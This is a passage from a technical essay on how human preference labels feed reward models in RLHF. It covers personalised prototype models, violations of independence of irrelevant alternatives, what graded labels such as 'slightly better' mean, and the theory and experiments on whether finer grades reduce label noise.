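PAL tries to give each annotator her own ideal without needing thousands of labels from her. An existing model first turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then maps these numbers into a space where distance is supposed to match people's sense of similarity. The ideal of annotator $i$ is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes that everyone shares:

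$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

Training fits the map, the prototypes $p_k$ and everyone's weights together, so a newcomer needs only her own $K$ weights. For a simplified version with a linear map, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with $K$ instead of with the much larger number of features, provided enough people contribute comparisons for learning the map and prototypes. They acknowledge that averaging prototypes limits which ideals the model can represent. For example, prototypes at 200 and 400 words can represent someone who wants 300 words, but not someone who wants 600.

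The results depend heavily on where the disagreement in the data came from. These are accuracies on new comparisons from people (or simulated people) in the training data:

| Data | Source of disagreement | One preference for all | Several prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2024 version | Human labels | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Images with colour filters | Researchers gave one group a taste for red and the other for blue | 75.4% | 95.2% |
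| Reddit summaries, 2025 version | One group always prefers the longer summary, the other the shorter | 58.9% | 92.8% |

The large gains appear only where researchers built in the disagreement. The 58.9% also comes from a different training method, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of extra prototypes. In that last experiment, PAL reached 91.6% with only ten comparisons from each new person, while the earlier methods stayed near 55%.

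Chen and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to the human datasets. The summary project gave its labellers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers, which would remove most differences in taste. In an image dataset whose labellers also worked from a rubric, different labellers agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had labelled. This explanation is plausible, but the model's accuracy of 59% is close to chance. It captured so little of what these labellers preferred that it could have missed real differences between them.

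None of this tests Coombs's theory very directly. In the 2025 summary experiment, one group wants summaries as long as possible and the other wants them as short as possible, so nobody has an ideal length, and two linear scores with opposite signs would explain the choices. And because PAL learns its own map, it can approximate almost any reward function, so accurate predictions wouldn't establish that people judge by distance from an ideal.

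The two most accurate results in the table come from a variant in which the ideal depends on the prompt. That seems sensible, since a good packing list is usually shorter than a good essay. This variant compares angles instead of distances, but both produce the same ranking because it gives every answer's vector the same length. On human image preferences, it scored 71.1%, against 69.3% for the variant with fixed ideals.

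Other researchers have modeled personal preferences without ideal points. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, for instance, trains the reward model further on a user's own comparisons before it scores new answers for that user. There still seems to be much to learn about individual tastes. When *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on user-specific preferences, the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every domain.

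### A third answer on the screen

Some forms show several answers and ask for the best one or for a full ranking. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to picking the best of several:

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The ratio of one answer's probability to another's is $e^{r_1 - r_2}$, whatever other answers are shown. Luce's choice rule implies this property, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

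Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example in which it fails. Three messages guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should get half the votes and the other two should share the rest. But the even split between "dog" and "cat" requires the model to score all three equally, so it predicts a third of the votes for each. A new option takes votes mainly from the options it resembles, which economists call the similarity effect.

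The two annotators with different ideal lengths produce the same effect, even if each obeys IIA. Given one 200-word answer and two near-identical 400-word answers, together they pick the short one about 49% of the time and each long one just under 26%. A reward model fitted to these picks scores the short answer 0.64 higher, although the annotators are evenly split between short and long.

The error can reverse the order of the scores. Xu and colleagues imagine that 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% another, and that the screen shows two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The two popular answers each get 30% of the picks and the unpopular one gets 40%, so the unpopular answer scores highest. Their general formula gives the size of majority needed to avoid this. If 80% of the sampled answers are of the popular kind, the required majority is 50% when the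 screen shows two answers, 60% with three and 66% with four. The required majority also grows as the language model gets better at producing popular answers.

Rankings avoid this problem if developers split them into pairs correctly. In the 60/40 example, a full ranking puts each popular answer above the unpopular one 60% of the time, because the number of answers of each kind on the screen doesn't change which kind a person ranks higher. If developers record only the winner and pair it with each loser, the error returns, and each popular answer beats the unpopular one in only 30 of 70 recorded pairs, or 43%.

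Splitting rankings into pairs doesn't remove the attraction effect, in which a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one look more appealing. Suppose answer 1 is brief, answer 2 is long but thorough, and answer 3 is as long as answer 2 but less thorough. Answer 3 is plainly worse than answer 2 but not plainly worse than answer 1, and adding it may lead some annotators to switch from answer 1 to answer 2. This influence would remain in every pair that developers extract from the ranking, and they couldn't tell from a pair of answers 1 and 2 that the annotator had also seen answer 3.

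Differences between people can't explain an attraction effect that raises answer 2's total share, because in any random-utility model a new option can take choices from existing options but never increase any existing option's share. *DeepHalo* (2026) therefore adjusts each option's value according to the other options shown. A negative adjustment for a similar option produces the similarity effect. If all adjustments are zero, the values don't depend on context.

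### Tests on model answers

Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, instructing it to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones otherwise. When each training example paired one GPT-3.5 answer with one GPT-4 answer, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. However, the experiment tested only one prompt and no human annotators.

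*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of similarity in 1.8 million votes from the public chatbot arena. Voters there see two answers at a time, so the votes can't directly test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but they can show whether one score per model predicts every matchup. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. In matchups between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted, relative to matchups between unrelated models.

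Correlated noise would explain this. If an annotator's impressions of two similar answers err in the same direction, the errors partly cancel and the better answer wins more reliably. In Thurstone's model, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the noise in the comparison by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 if unrelated models have none. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues can't tell the two explanations apart with these data.

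A direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) used language models as judges, with 200 prompts and up to three answers shown at a time. Replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a sibling of answer 1's model raised the log-odds of choosing answer 2 over answer 1 by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This effect was modest, since a perfect copy that took half of answer 1's votes would have raised them by $\log 2$, or 0.69.

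The similarity effect was even smaller within individual prompts, at 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges showed a clear shift. Sibling models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can create an apparent similarity effect when votes are combined across prompts. Reward models compare answers to the same prompt, so I think the smaller figure is more relevant.

The evidence from people is limited. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. The similarity effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the shift was 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). In human comparisons of summaries, they found that choices between two outputs of the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores predicted, but this didn't hold in the training portion alone.

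No one seems to have tested the attraction effect on people comparing model answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tests language models, adapting a 1982 design by Huber and colleagues in which one group chooses between two products and another group also sees a decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) finds the effect when language models choose between job candidates, and notes that in people it can vanish or reverse depending on how the decoy compares with the other options. A test on annotators would be fairly cheap. One group would see two answers, and another would see the same two plus a shortened, worse copy of one. Researchers would then compare how often each group prefers the original of that copy.

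## What does an annotator mean by "slightly better"?

When a form has graded options, the annotator reports a degree as well as which answer is better. In everyday English, "slightly better" can refer to strength (answer 1 is a little more useful to me), confidence (I think answer 1 is better, but I could be wrong) or population share (somewhat more than half of people would pick answer 1).

### Strength, confidence and share

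Some pairs pull the readings apart:

| Pair | How much better, for her? | How sure is she? | How many would agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical packing lists, except that one has a spelling mistake | Hardly at all | Certain | Nearly everyone |
| Two answers that give different doses of a medicine | A great deal, whichever is right | Close to guessing | She can't tell |
| The same advice with jokes and without, for someone who hates jokes | A lot | Certain | Perhaps half |

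An annotator who reports strength would tick "slightly better" for the corrected packing list, while one who reports confidence or share would tick "much better". In the medicine example, an annotator who reports confidence would tick "slightly better" even though a wrong dose could be dangerous.

Under random utility, the three readings put pairs in the same order only if the noise is the same for every pair and everyone has the same values. The chance that an annotator chooses answer 1 depends on the gap in value divided by the noise scale $\tau$, whereas the strength of her preference is the gap alone. Suppose the spelling correction is worth 0.1 to her and the noise scale is only 0.02, because nobody misses the mistake. The ratio is 5, so she picks the corrected list 99.3% of the time. Suppose also that a correct proof is worth 2 more to her than a flawed one, but the noise scale is 4.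 The ratio is then 0.5, so she picks the correct proof 62% of the time. If everyone is like her, a reward model fitted to these choices learns a score difference ten times as large for the spelling as for the proof, although she cares twenty times as much about the proof.

HelpSteer2 offers some evidence that its annotators reported strength. They rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the combined preference and the difference in ratings. 58% of slight preferences went with a difference of one point, and 93% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four. But the same people gave the ratings and the grades in one sitting, so they may have kept the two consistent, and people are usually surer about large differences anyway. Pairs with equal ratings are more informative. Annotators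 still leaned consistently towards one answer in 45.5% of them, and some of these may be small but certain improvements, like the corrected spelling.

Some forms use one grade for both near-equal answers and annotator uncertainty. The weakest option on Meta's form for Llama 2 was "negligibly better / unsure", and Afsharrad and colleagues define their middle grade as covering both answers that are about equal and annotators who can't decide. An annotator who clearly sees a trivial difference therefore gives the same label as one who is guessing.

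Developers can also change how they interpret the labels after collecting them. Wang and colleagues asked annotators about the strength of their preferences, but then dropped pairs with a combined grade of 0 because they took an average near zero to indicate low confidence. Annotators who are certain of their preferences but disagree with each other can also average to zero.

### Whose standard does she report?

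If the annotator who hates jokes knows that the developer wants a friendly tone, she also has to decide whether to report her own preference, guess what most users would like, or apply the developer's taste.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for an annotator. Under "extension", she answers as the designers would, so they can overrule her whenever they disagree. Under "evidence", she tells the designers something they don't know, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is right, or about what the community thinks. Under "authority", she belongs to a representative group entitled to decide how the system behaves, much like a jury or a small legislature, and her choice counts because she is a member of that group.

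Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Yet part of the instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of helpfulness to use. Coyne expects that, given such instructions, some annotators will guess at company policy, some will follow their own judgement and some will think of the public. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

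He gives sample questions that would each point annotators towards a single role. "Which best fits company policy?" requires the annotator to apply the designers' standard. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for evidence about the community, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" leaves the decision to her.

An annotator's role also affects what "slightly better" could sensibly mean. An annotator standing in for OpenAI's researchers might use it to express low confidence about which answer they would choose. If she is on a representative panel, it more naturally describes how strongly she herself prefers one answer, and the developer can count the panel's votes to learn what share of people prefer each answer.

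Coyne's distinction also matters for data cleaning. If annotators are estimating a fact or the designers' wishes, disagreement is mostly error, so it makes sense to favour labels that agree. If they represent a population, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. Keeping the three most similar labels, as Wang and colleagues did, suits the first purpose but would distort a measurement of a population's preferences. Coyne likewise thinks a yes-or-no summary is usually enough for extension or for facts, but that estimates of community preferences need a proportion.

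### The numbers engineers attach to grades

Engineers have had to choose numbers for the grades without settling any of this. The three schemes below, which Afsharrad and colleagues list, show how much those numbers vary. The last column gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the score difference at which the loss for a soft label $p$ is lowest.

| Grade | Llama 2 margin | HelpSteer2 loss weight | Apple soft label | Score difference implied by the soft label |
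|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | no such grade | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A margin treats the grade as a measure of how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. Training subtracts the margin $m$ from the score difference before computing the loss, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - m)$, where answer 1 is the preferred answer. If answer 1 leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 without a margin. With a margin of 3 it is 1.31, the same as if answer 1 were one point behind and there were no margin. A stronger grade gets a larger margin, measured in the same units as the scores, so answer 1 must lead by more to reach the same loss.

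The loss weights are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe them as equivalent to showing the model a strongly graded pair more often, so one "much better" counts as much as three ticks of "slightly better". This could mean that strong feelings should count for more, which treats the grade as strength, or that strong grades are more reliable, which treats it as confidence. If everyone prefers answer 1, the weights don't change the best score difference, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows whether the weight is 1 or 3. They matter only when ticks conflict or when the model has to trade one pair off against another.

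Soft labels treat the grade as a probability. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, calls them target preference probabilities and uses the Bradley-Terry model, which it says gives the probability that a human annotator prefers one answer. That could mean the share of annotators who prefer it or how often one annotator would choose it. Unlike the other two schemes, a soft label also sets an upper limit on the score difference. If every annotator ticks "slightly better" for the corrected packing list, training reduces the difference whenever it exceeds 1.10.

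Apple's numbers also imply uneven steps between grades. Moving from "negligibly" to "slightly" better adds 0.48 to the score difference, while moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21. With a drift penalty of strength 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other by 3 if it is "slightly better" and by 19 if it is "significantly better". Apple justified the order of the four probabilities by intuition and treated the exact numbers as settings to choose. When it collected the labels, it also emphasised its own values and standards, which is extension in Coyne's terms. Labels that follow a company's standard may not show how likely a person is to prefer an answer.

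*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability. Developers can get one without interpreting any grade, by averaging two-option votes from several people. If three out of four people choose the same option, its label is 0.75, the same number that Apple assigns to one person's "slightly better".

Apple's numbers can be checked against how often annotators agree. If "slightly better" corresponds to a share of 75%, a second annotator shown the same pair should choose the same answer about 75% of the time, rising to 95% for "significantly better". The next year's paper, also called *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), reports that human graders differ on about 20–30% of preference data, usually where the prompt is subjective, difficult or obscure. If two graders saw each pair,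 they agreed 70–80% of the time. The four soft labels could average to that rate if weak grades are common, but an overall rate can't confirm any individual label.

We can check the confidence reading by asking the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small repeat test in which the rate for "much better" was 74%, well below 95%. The test used a different form, but its result is a reason to doubt that a strong grade means near certainty.

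### Defining the grade as a population share

Liu and colleagues propose defining the options in the annotators' instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think answer 1 is better, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. The developer can then use 0.75 or 0.25 directly in the loss.

This has an advantage over Apple's approach, since the annotator and the engineer would be using the same number. But Liu and colleagues don't use one number consistently. They use 0.75 in the guideline and 0.8 in their experiments, where a reward model generated the labels instead of people. Their conclusion gives 70% as an example, and their lay summary for the conference gives 60% for "slightly better". Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.8 implies a score difference of 1.39, more than three times the 0.41 implied by 0.6. These numbers may only be illustrations, and a developer could settle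 on any one of them, but their range shows that the phrase "slightly better" does little to specify a probability on its own.

Under the guideline, an annotator also has to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting her own, even if she hates jokes and would normally tick "much better" for the plain answer. A label of 0.5 would mean that the population is evenly divided, so "same as" would be the right tick even if each half strongly preferred a different answer. Annotators would need careful training to use the words that way.

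### Can people estimate the share?

Research on verbal probabilities suggests that people attach very different numbers to the same phrase. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described asking colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing a definition doesn't ensure that readers will adopt it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers typically put it well below that, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Their estimates were closer to the definition when the numbers were printed beside the phrase. Annotators who read the 75% rule once and then see only "slightly better" on the button would probably go back to using their own meaning.

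Even with percentages on the buttons, an annotator would still have to estimate what other people think. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed estimated that more than 60% of others would agree too, while those who refused estimated about a third. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices the false consensus effect.

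It need not be irrational, as Robyn Dawes later pointed out, because one's own choice is evidence about other people. Suppose an annotator at first considers every share of people preferring answer 1, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate of that share becomes 2/3 if she prefers answer 1 herself and 1/3 if she prefers answer 2. These estimates are close to the students' figures.

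Liu and colleagues accept that no annotator knows the population share, and rely on individual errors cancelling out. They cite Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Guesses about shares may not cancel so well. If 80% of people prefer answer 1, the majority estimate 67% and the minority 33%, so both groups are too low. In general the average estimate is

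$$\tfrac{2}{3}z + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - z) = \frac{1+z}{3}$$

which is 0.6 when $z = 0.8$. A reward model trained on these estimates learns a score difference of 0.41, instead of the 1.39 it would learn if the same people simply ticked the answer they preferred.

Annotators usually know more than their own preference, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A good forecaster's estimates are calibrated, meaning that among all the pairs for which she estimates 75%, the true shares average 75%. Marginal unbiasedness requires that among all the pairs with a true share of 75%, the labels average 75%. Labels can satisfy both conditions only if they are all exactly right. (Calibration makes the covariance between label and share equal to the variance of the labels, and unbiasedness makes it equal to the variance of the shares, so the variance of the error is zero.) An annotator who follows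 the guideline as well as her knowledge allows will therefore break the condition that Liu and colleagues' theory requires.

Biased estimates can still be useful when labels are scarce. In the 80% example, a single two-option tick has an average squared error of 0.16, because it is always 0 or 1, compared with 0.058 for a single estimate of 2/3 or 1/3. Averaged estimates are more accurate with up to three annotators per pair. With four or more, averaged ticks are more accurate, because extra labels reduce the noise but not the bias. A reward model that pools across thousands of similar pairs is closer to the case with four or more annotators.

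A developer who knew that every label followed $(1+z)/3$ could undo the bias by multiplying the average by three and subtracting one. In practice, the shrinkage would vary between pairs. Everybody can see why others would prefer the corrected spelling, so estimates should be close to the true share. For jokes, most annotators know little beyond their own reaction. If 90% of people prefer the version without jokes but each annotator knows only her own taste, the labels average 0.63, which is lower than the 0.70 for a pair where everyone correctly estimates a share of 70%.

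## When do more grades help a reward model learn?

An annotator who estimates a population share from her own taste will tend to be wrong in a predictable direction. The main theoretical case for graded feedback needs her errors to cancel. Liu and colleagues, in the paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, proved that finer grades make reward-model training less noisy, provided that the labels for each pair average to its preference share. This proviso is marginal unbiasedness. With $Z$ for the numerical label and $z$ for the share, it requires

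$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{prompt, answer 1, answer 2}] = z$$

### From two options to many

When annotators choose between two options, the condition requires nothing beyond the usual assumption that a randomly drawn annotator picks the answer she prefers. The average label also determines the whole distribution of labels. For example, an average of 0.8 means that 80% of the labels are ones and 20% are zeros.

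With a third grade, many mixes of grades average to the same share. Suppose the share is 0.8 and the grades are 0, 0.5 and 1. If annotators choose 0.5 with probability $t$, for any $t$ from 0 to 0.4, the labels average 0.8 as long as they choose 1 with probability $0.8 - t/2$ and 0 with probability $0.2 - t/2$. At $t = 0$, nobody uses the middle grade and the form works like a two-option one.

Liu and colleagues prove that an unbiased rule exists for any set of grades that runs from 0 to 1. The simplest is randomised rounding, which uses only the two grades on either side of the share $z$. If these are $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$, the annotator ticks $b$ with chance $(z-a)/(b-a)$ and $a$ otherwise. At a share of 0.8, she ticks 0.5 with chance 0.4 and 1 with chance 0.6, so her expected grade is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.8$.

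Randomised rounding is the case $t = 0.4$, where annotators use the middle grade as often as the condition allows. The label's variance is $0.16 - t/4$, so randomised rounding also gives the least noisy unbiased labels. Marginal unbiasedness alone does not guarantee lower variance, because annotators who never use the middle grade also satisfy it.

### The same target with less noise

Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, every unbiased scale has the same expected loss and the same best reward model. With unlimited data, a developer would gain nothing from a finer form. With limited data, the noise in individual labels matters, and under randomised rounding the variance of a label is $(z-a)(b-z)$. For a share of 0.8:

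| Numbers for the grades | What annotators tick | Variance of one label | Standard error of the average of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (20%) or 1 (80%) | 0.16 | 0.089 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (40%) or 1 (60%) | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%) or 1 (20%) | 0.01 | 0.022 |

The same variance appears in training, where the slope of the loss for one label is $p - Z$. Once the model correctly predicts a probability of 0.8, a two-option label still pushes it by 0.2 in one direction most of the time and occasionally by 0.8 in the other. These pushes cancel on average but make the scores fluctuate. On the five-grade scale, the pushes are 0.2 and 0.05.

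A tie option reduces label variance most for evenly split pairs. If $z = 0.5$, a two-option label has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, while a tie labelled 0.5 has none. Liu and colleagues use this case to explain their result to a general audience, saying that someone who has to choose between tied answers adds noise whichever she picks, and that a third option removes it.

More grades can reduce label variance only slightly when a pair is near-unanimous. At a share of 0.99, two-option labels have a variance of 0.0099, so no scale can reduce it by more than that.

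### When one scale is better than another

Liu and colleagues introduce hierarchical expectation as a general way to compare two scales. It holds between a fine label $Z$ and a coarse label $Z'$ if the average coarse label for a given fine label equals that fine label, or $\mathbb{E}[Z' \mid Z] = Z$. Someone who had only the fine labels could then produce the coarse ones by adding random noise.

Three-grade labels at a share of 0.8 become two-option labels if every 1 stays a 1 and a fair coin toss turns each 0.5 into a 0 or a 1. The result is 1 with probability $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$, exactly as on a two-option form. Five-grade labels at the same share become three-grade labels if a fair coin toss turns each 0.75 into a 0.5 or a 1.

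The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign $\epsilon_i$, plus or minus one, to each of $n$ training examples. Then search the whole class for the reward model $r$ whose losses line up best with those signs. The more flexible the class and the noisier the labels, the better the match. Liu and colleagues show that if $Z$ is the hierarchical expectation of $Z'$, then

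$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i\, L_i(r, Z_i)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i\, L_i(r, Z'_i)\Big]$$

where $L_i(r, Z_i)$ is the loss of model $r$ on example $i$. The inequality follows from the linearity of the loss. For fixed signs, each model's total is a linear function of the labels, and the maximum of many linear functions is convex. Adding noise to the input of a convex function can raise its average but can't lower it.

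A standard result then limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. This limit gets smaller as Rademacher complexity falls, so finer labels give a better guarantee from the same number of comparisons.

A tighter bound on a reward model's error doesn't ensure a more accurate model, because the actual error can be far below the bound. The inequality also allows equality, so finer labels may not improve the bound at all, and it doesn't specify the size of any improvement. Much of the complexity comes from the network's flexibility, which finer labels don't change. The comparison holds the number of labels fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where annotators take longer to choose among five options than between two.

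The theorem also doesn't favour every form with more grades. Suppose one form has the grades 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At a share of 0.8, the four-grade labels are less noisy, with a variance of 0.027 against 0.06. At an even split they are noisier, with a variance of 0.028 against zero, because the four-grade form has no option for a tie. So neither set of labels can be turned into the other for every pair by adding noise.

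HelpSteer2's form, for example, has six grades and no tie. If its grades stood for evenly spaced numbers, the variance at an even split would be 0.01, and leaving out the tie would matter very little. If "slightly better" stood for 0.75 and "slightly worse" for 0.25, the variance would be 0.0625, about a quarter of what a two-option form produces.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a public collection of preference pairs from Skywork. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as an oracle, rather than asking people to grade the pairs again, and converted the difference between its scores for the two answers in each pair into a preference share. They then drew two-grade, three-grade and five-grade labels from that share by randomised rounding, and used the share itself as a fourth set of labels. With these labels they trained two much smaller reward models,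 built on Llama 1B and Gemma 2B.

The gains were clearest in tests on comparisons unlike those in the training data. The last column, which is calculated from the theory rather than measured in the experiment, gives the average variance a label would have if preference shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the Llama model on unfamiliar data | Average label variance |
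|---|---|---|
| Two grades (0, 1) | 0.767 | 0.167 |
| Three grades (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.802 | 0.042 |
| Five grades (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) | 0.810 | 0.012 |
| The oracle's share | 0.819 | 0 |

The tie option accounts for two thirds of the improvement from two grades to the oracle's share. That fits the calculation, in which the tie option removes three quarters of the noise, leaving little for the next two grades to remove. On this evidence, a developer who can add only one option to a two-option form should add "about the same".

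Liu and colleagues also claim an improvement on new pairs of the same kind as the training data, but the differences were close to the spread between repeated runs, so the improvement is hard to distinguish from chance.

The size of any gain also depends on how the experiment converted scores into shares. It divided the oracle's score differences by a hand-set temperature of 20/3. A difference of 10 points then corresponds to a share of 82%, where two-option labels are noisy and finer grades can help a lot. Without the temperature, the same 10 points would correspond to a share above 99.99%, and all four kinds of label would almost always be 1. The experiment therefore shows what finer grades can do when many pairs are contested, but a hand-set temperature can't show how contested real pairs are.

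In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of tied samples in the training data. They conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves the reward model, but the gains were small and uneven, so they are weak support for any particular proportion.

Ties probably help only up to a point. If two hiking lists are equally good but one is twice as long, a label of 0.5 trains the reward model not to favor length. But a model trained only on ties can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every answer the same score. The variance argument compares a tie with a forced choice on the same pair, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to label a near-equal pair or a lopsided one next.

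Randomised rounding can also produce a tie when most people prefer one answer. On a three-grade form, a pair with a share of 0.8 produces a tie 40% of the time. If shares were spread evenly, half of all labels would be ties, and a quarter of those ties would come from pairs where at least three quarters of people agreed on the better answer. A developer who threw out ties as uninformative would lose evidence about pairs that most people find easy.

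### What simulated annotators leave out

All the graded labels in these experiments came from the rule Liu and colleagues use to show that unbiased labels exist, so they were marginally unbiased by construction. The results show that less noisy labels around the right average can help a small reward model, but they can't show that people produce such labels.

The experiments resemble knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities of a large one. A two-grade label is only a random draw from the oracle's probability, while a five-grade label conveys most of the information in that probability. The large model has a probability for every pair, but a person who ticks "slightly better" may not have one in mind.

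Training on grades from real people has given mixed results. Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2 labels to compare six ways of learning from grades. Soft labels ranked last on RewardBench with two base models and first with the third.

Overall tie rates can't settle whether people round at random. On a form with five evenly spaced grades, and with evenly spread shares, annotators would produce ties 25% of the time whether they rounded at random or always ticked the nearest grade. MultiPref's tie rate of 26% fits both.

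Several labels for the same pair provide a better test. If annotators use randomised rounding of the true share, all their labels must fall on one grade or two neighbouring ones. Neighbouring grades on HelpSteer2's scale from −3 to 3 are at most two points apart, but in the 10% of tasks that Wang and colleagues removed, even the three closest labels spanned more than two points. Randomised rounding of a common share therefore can't describe those tasks. HelpSteer2's annotators were grading strength and had not been asked to estimate a share, so annotators with different instructions might behave differently.

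Randomised rounding is also an odd description of people who report their own preferences. If the share who prefer answer 1 is 0.8, the rule implies that everyone ticks either answer 1 or a tie on the three-grade form, including the one person in five who prefers answer 2.

### Honest labels with the wrong average

Marginal unbiasedness could still hold under some other rule, so the important question is whether ordinary, honest grading satisfies it. Suppose 80% of people mildly prefer answer 1 and tick "slightly better", with a label of 0.75. The other 20% strongly prefer answer 2, for a label of 0. Nobody has misreported anything, and the average is

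$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.60$$

although the share is 0.80. The reward model learns a score difference of 0.41 where the share calls for 1.39. More annotators would only make it surer of the lower figure.

Changing the number for "slightly better" doesn't solve the problem. With 0.6, the value in Liu and colleagues' lay summary, the average is 0.48, and the reward model scores answer 2 higher even though four in five people prefer answer 1. Only a label of 1 gives an average of 0.80, and then mild preferences count the same as strong ones, so the grade has no effect.

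The condition fails whenever the two sides hedge in the wrong proportions. Let $h_1$ be the average distance from 1 of the labels given by people who prefer answer 1, and $h_2$ the average distance from 0 of those given by people who prefer answer 2. The average label is $z(1-h_1) + (1-z)h_2$, which equals $z$ only if

$$z\,h_1 = (1-z)\,h_2$$

When the majority's share is 0.8, the minority must hedge four times as much as the majority. Nobody who prefers answer 2 should give a label above 0.5, so $h_2$ is at most 0.5 and $h_1$ at most 0.125. The majority's labels must then average at least 0.875. If most of the majority tick "slightly better" at 0.75, the minority cannot restore the balance with honest labels.

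People who report how strong their preference is have no reason to hedge in these proportions. For example, a large majority may mildly prefer the tidier of two packing lists, while a few people strongly object to it because it leaves out a medicine they need. People who report confidence might come closer to these proportions if those in the minority tend to suspect that they are and choose more cautious grades. That is a guess about psychology, and annotators who like an unpopular style may be entirely sure they like it.

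Some developers may prefer 0.60 to 0.80 here. If they want to avoid answers that a minority strongly dislikes, it makes sense to count how strongly the minority feels. But then they aren't trying to learn the preference share anymore, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of scales doesn't apply, because changing the scale changes the target as well as the noise.

Like the biased estimates of the share, these labels can still be more accurate when data is very scarce. In the 80/20 example, the graded labels have a variance of 0.09, against 0.16 for two-option ticks, but they also have a squared bias of 0.04. With one label per pair, the average squared error is therefore 0.13 for graded labels and 0.16 for two-option ticks. With two labels per pair, the ticks are more accurate, with an error of 0.080 against 0.085.

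### How far Galton's ox goes

Liu and colleagues defend marginal unbiasedness by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd. Their example is Galton's ox, whose weight visitors to a livestock show guessed. The example is even better than they suggest, because the mean guess was exactly right. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the published weight of 1,198 pounds was a slip for the 1,197 in the organiser's letter. The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean was far more accurate than a typical guess.

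Galton's own article, however, reported the median, which he thought more democratic. He gave the mean only in a later reply to a reader. Wallis puts the correct median at 1,208 pounds, 11 pounds too high. The mean and median differed because the low guesses tended to be further off than the high ones. The mean is the relevant figure for reward models, but Galton's data show that two reasonable ways of pooling the same guesses can give different results.

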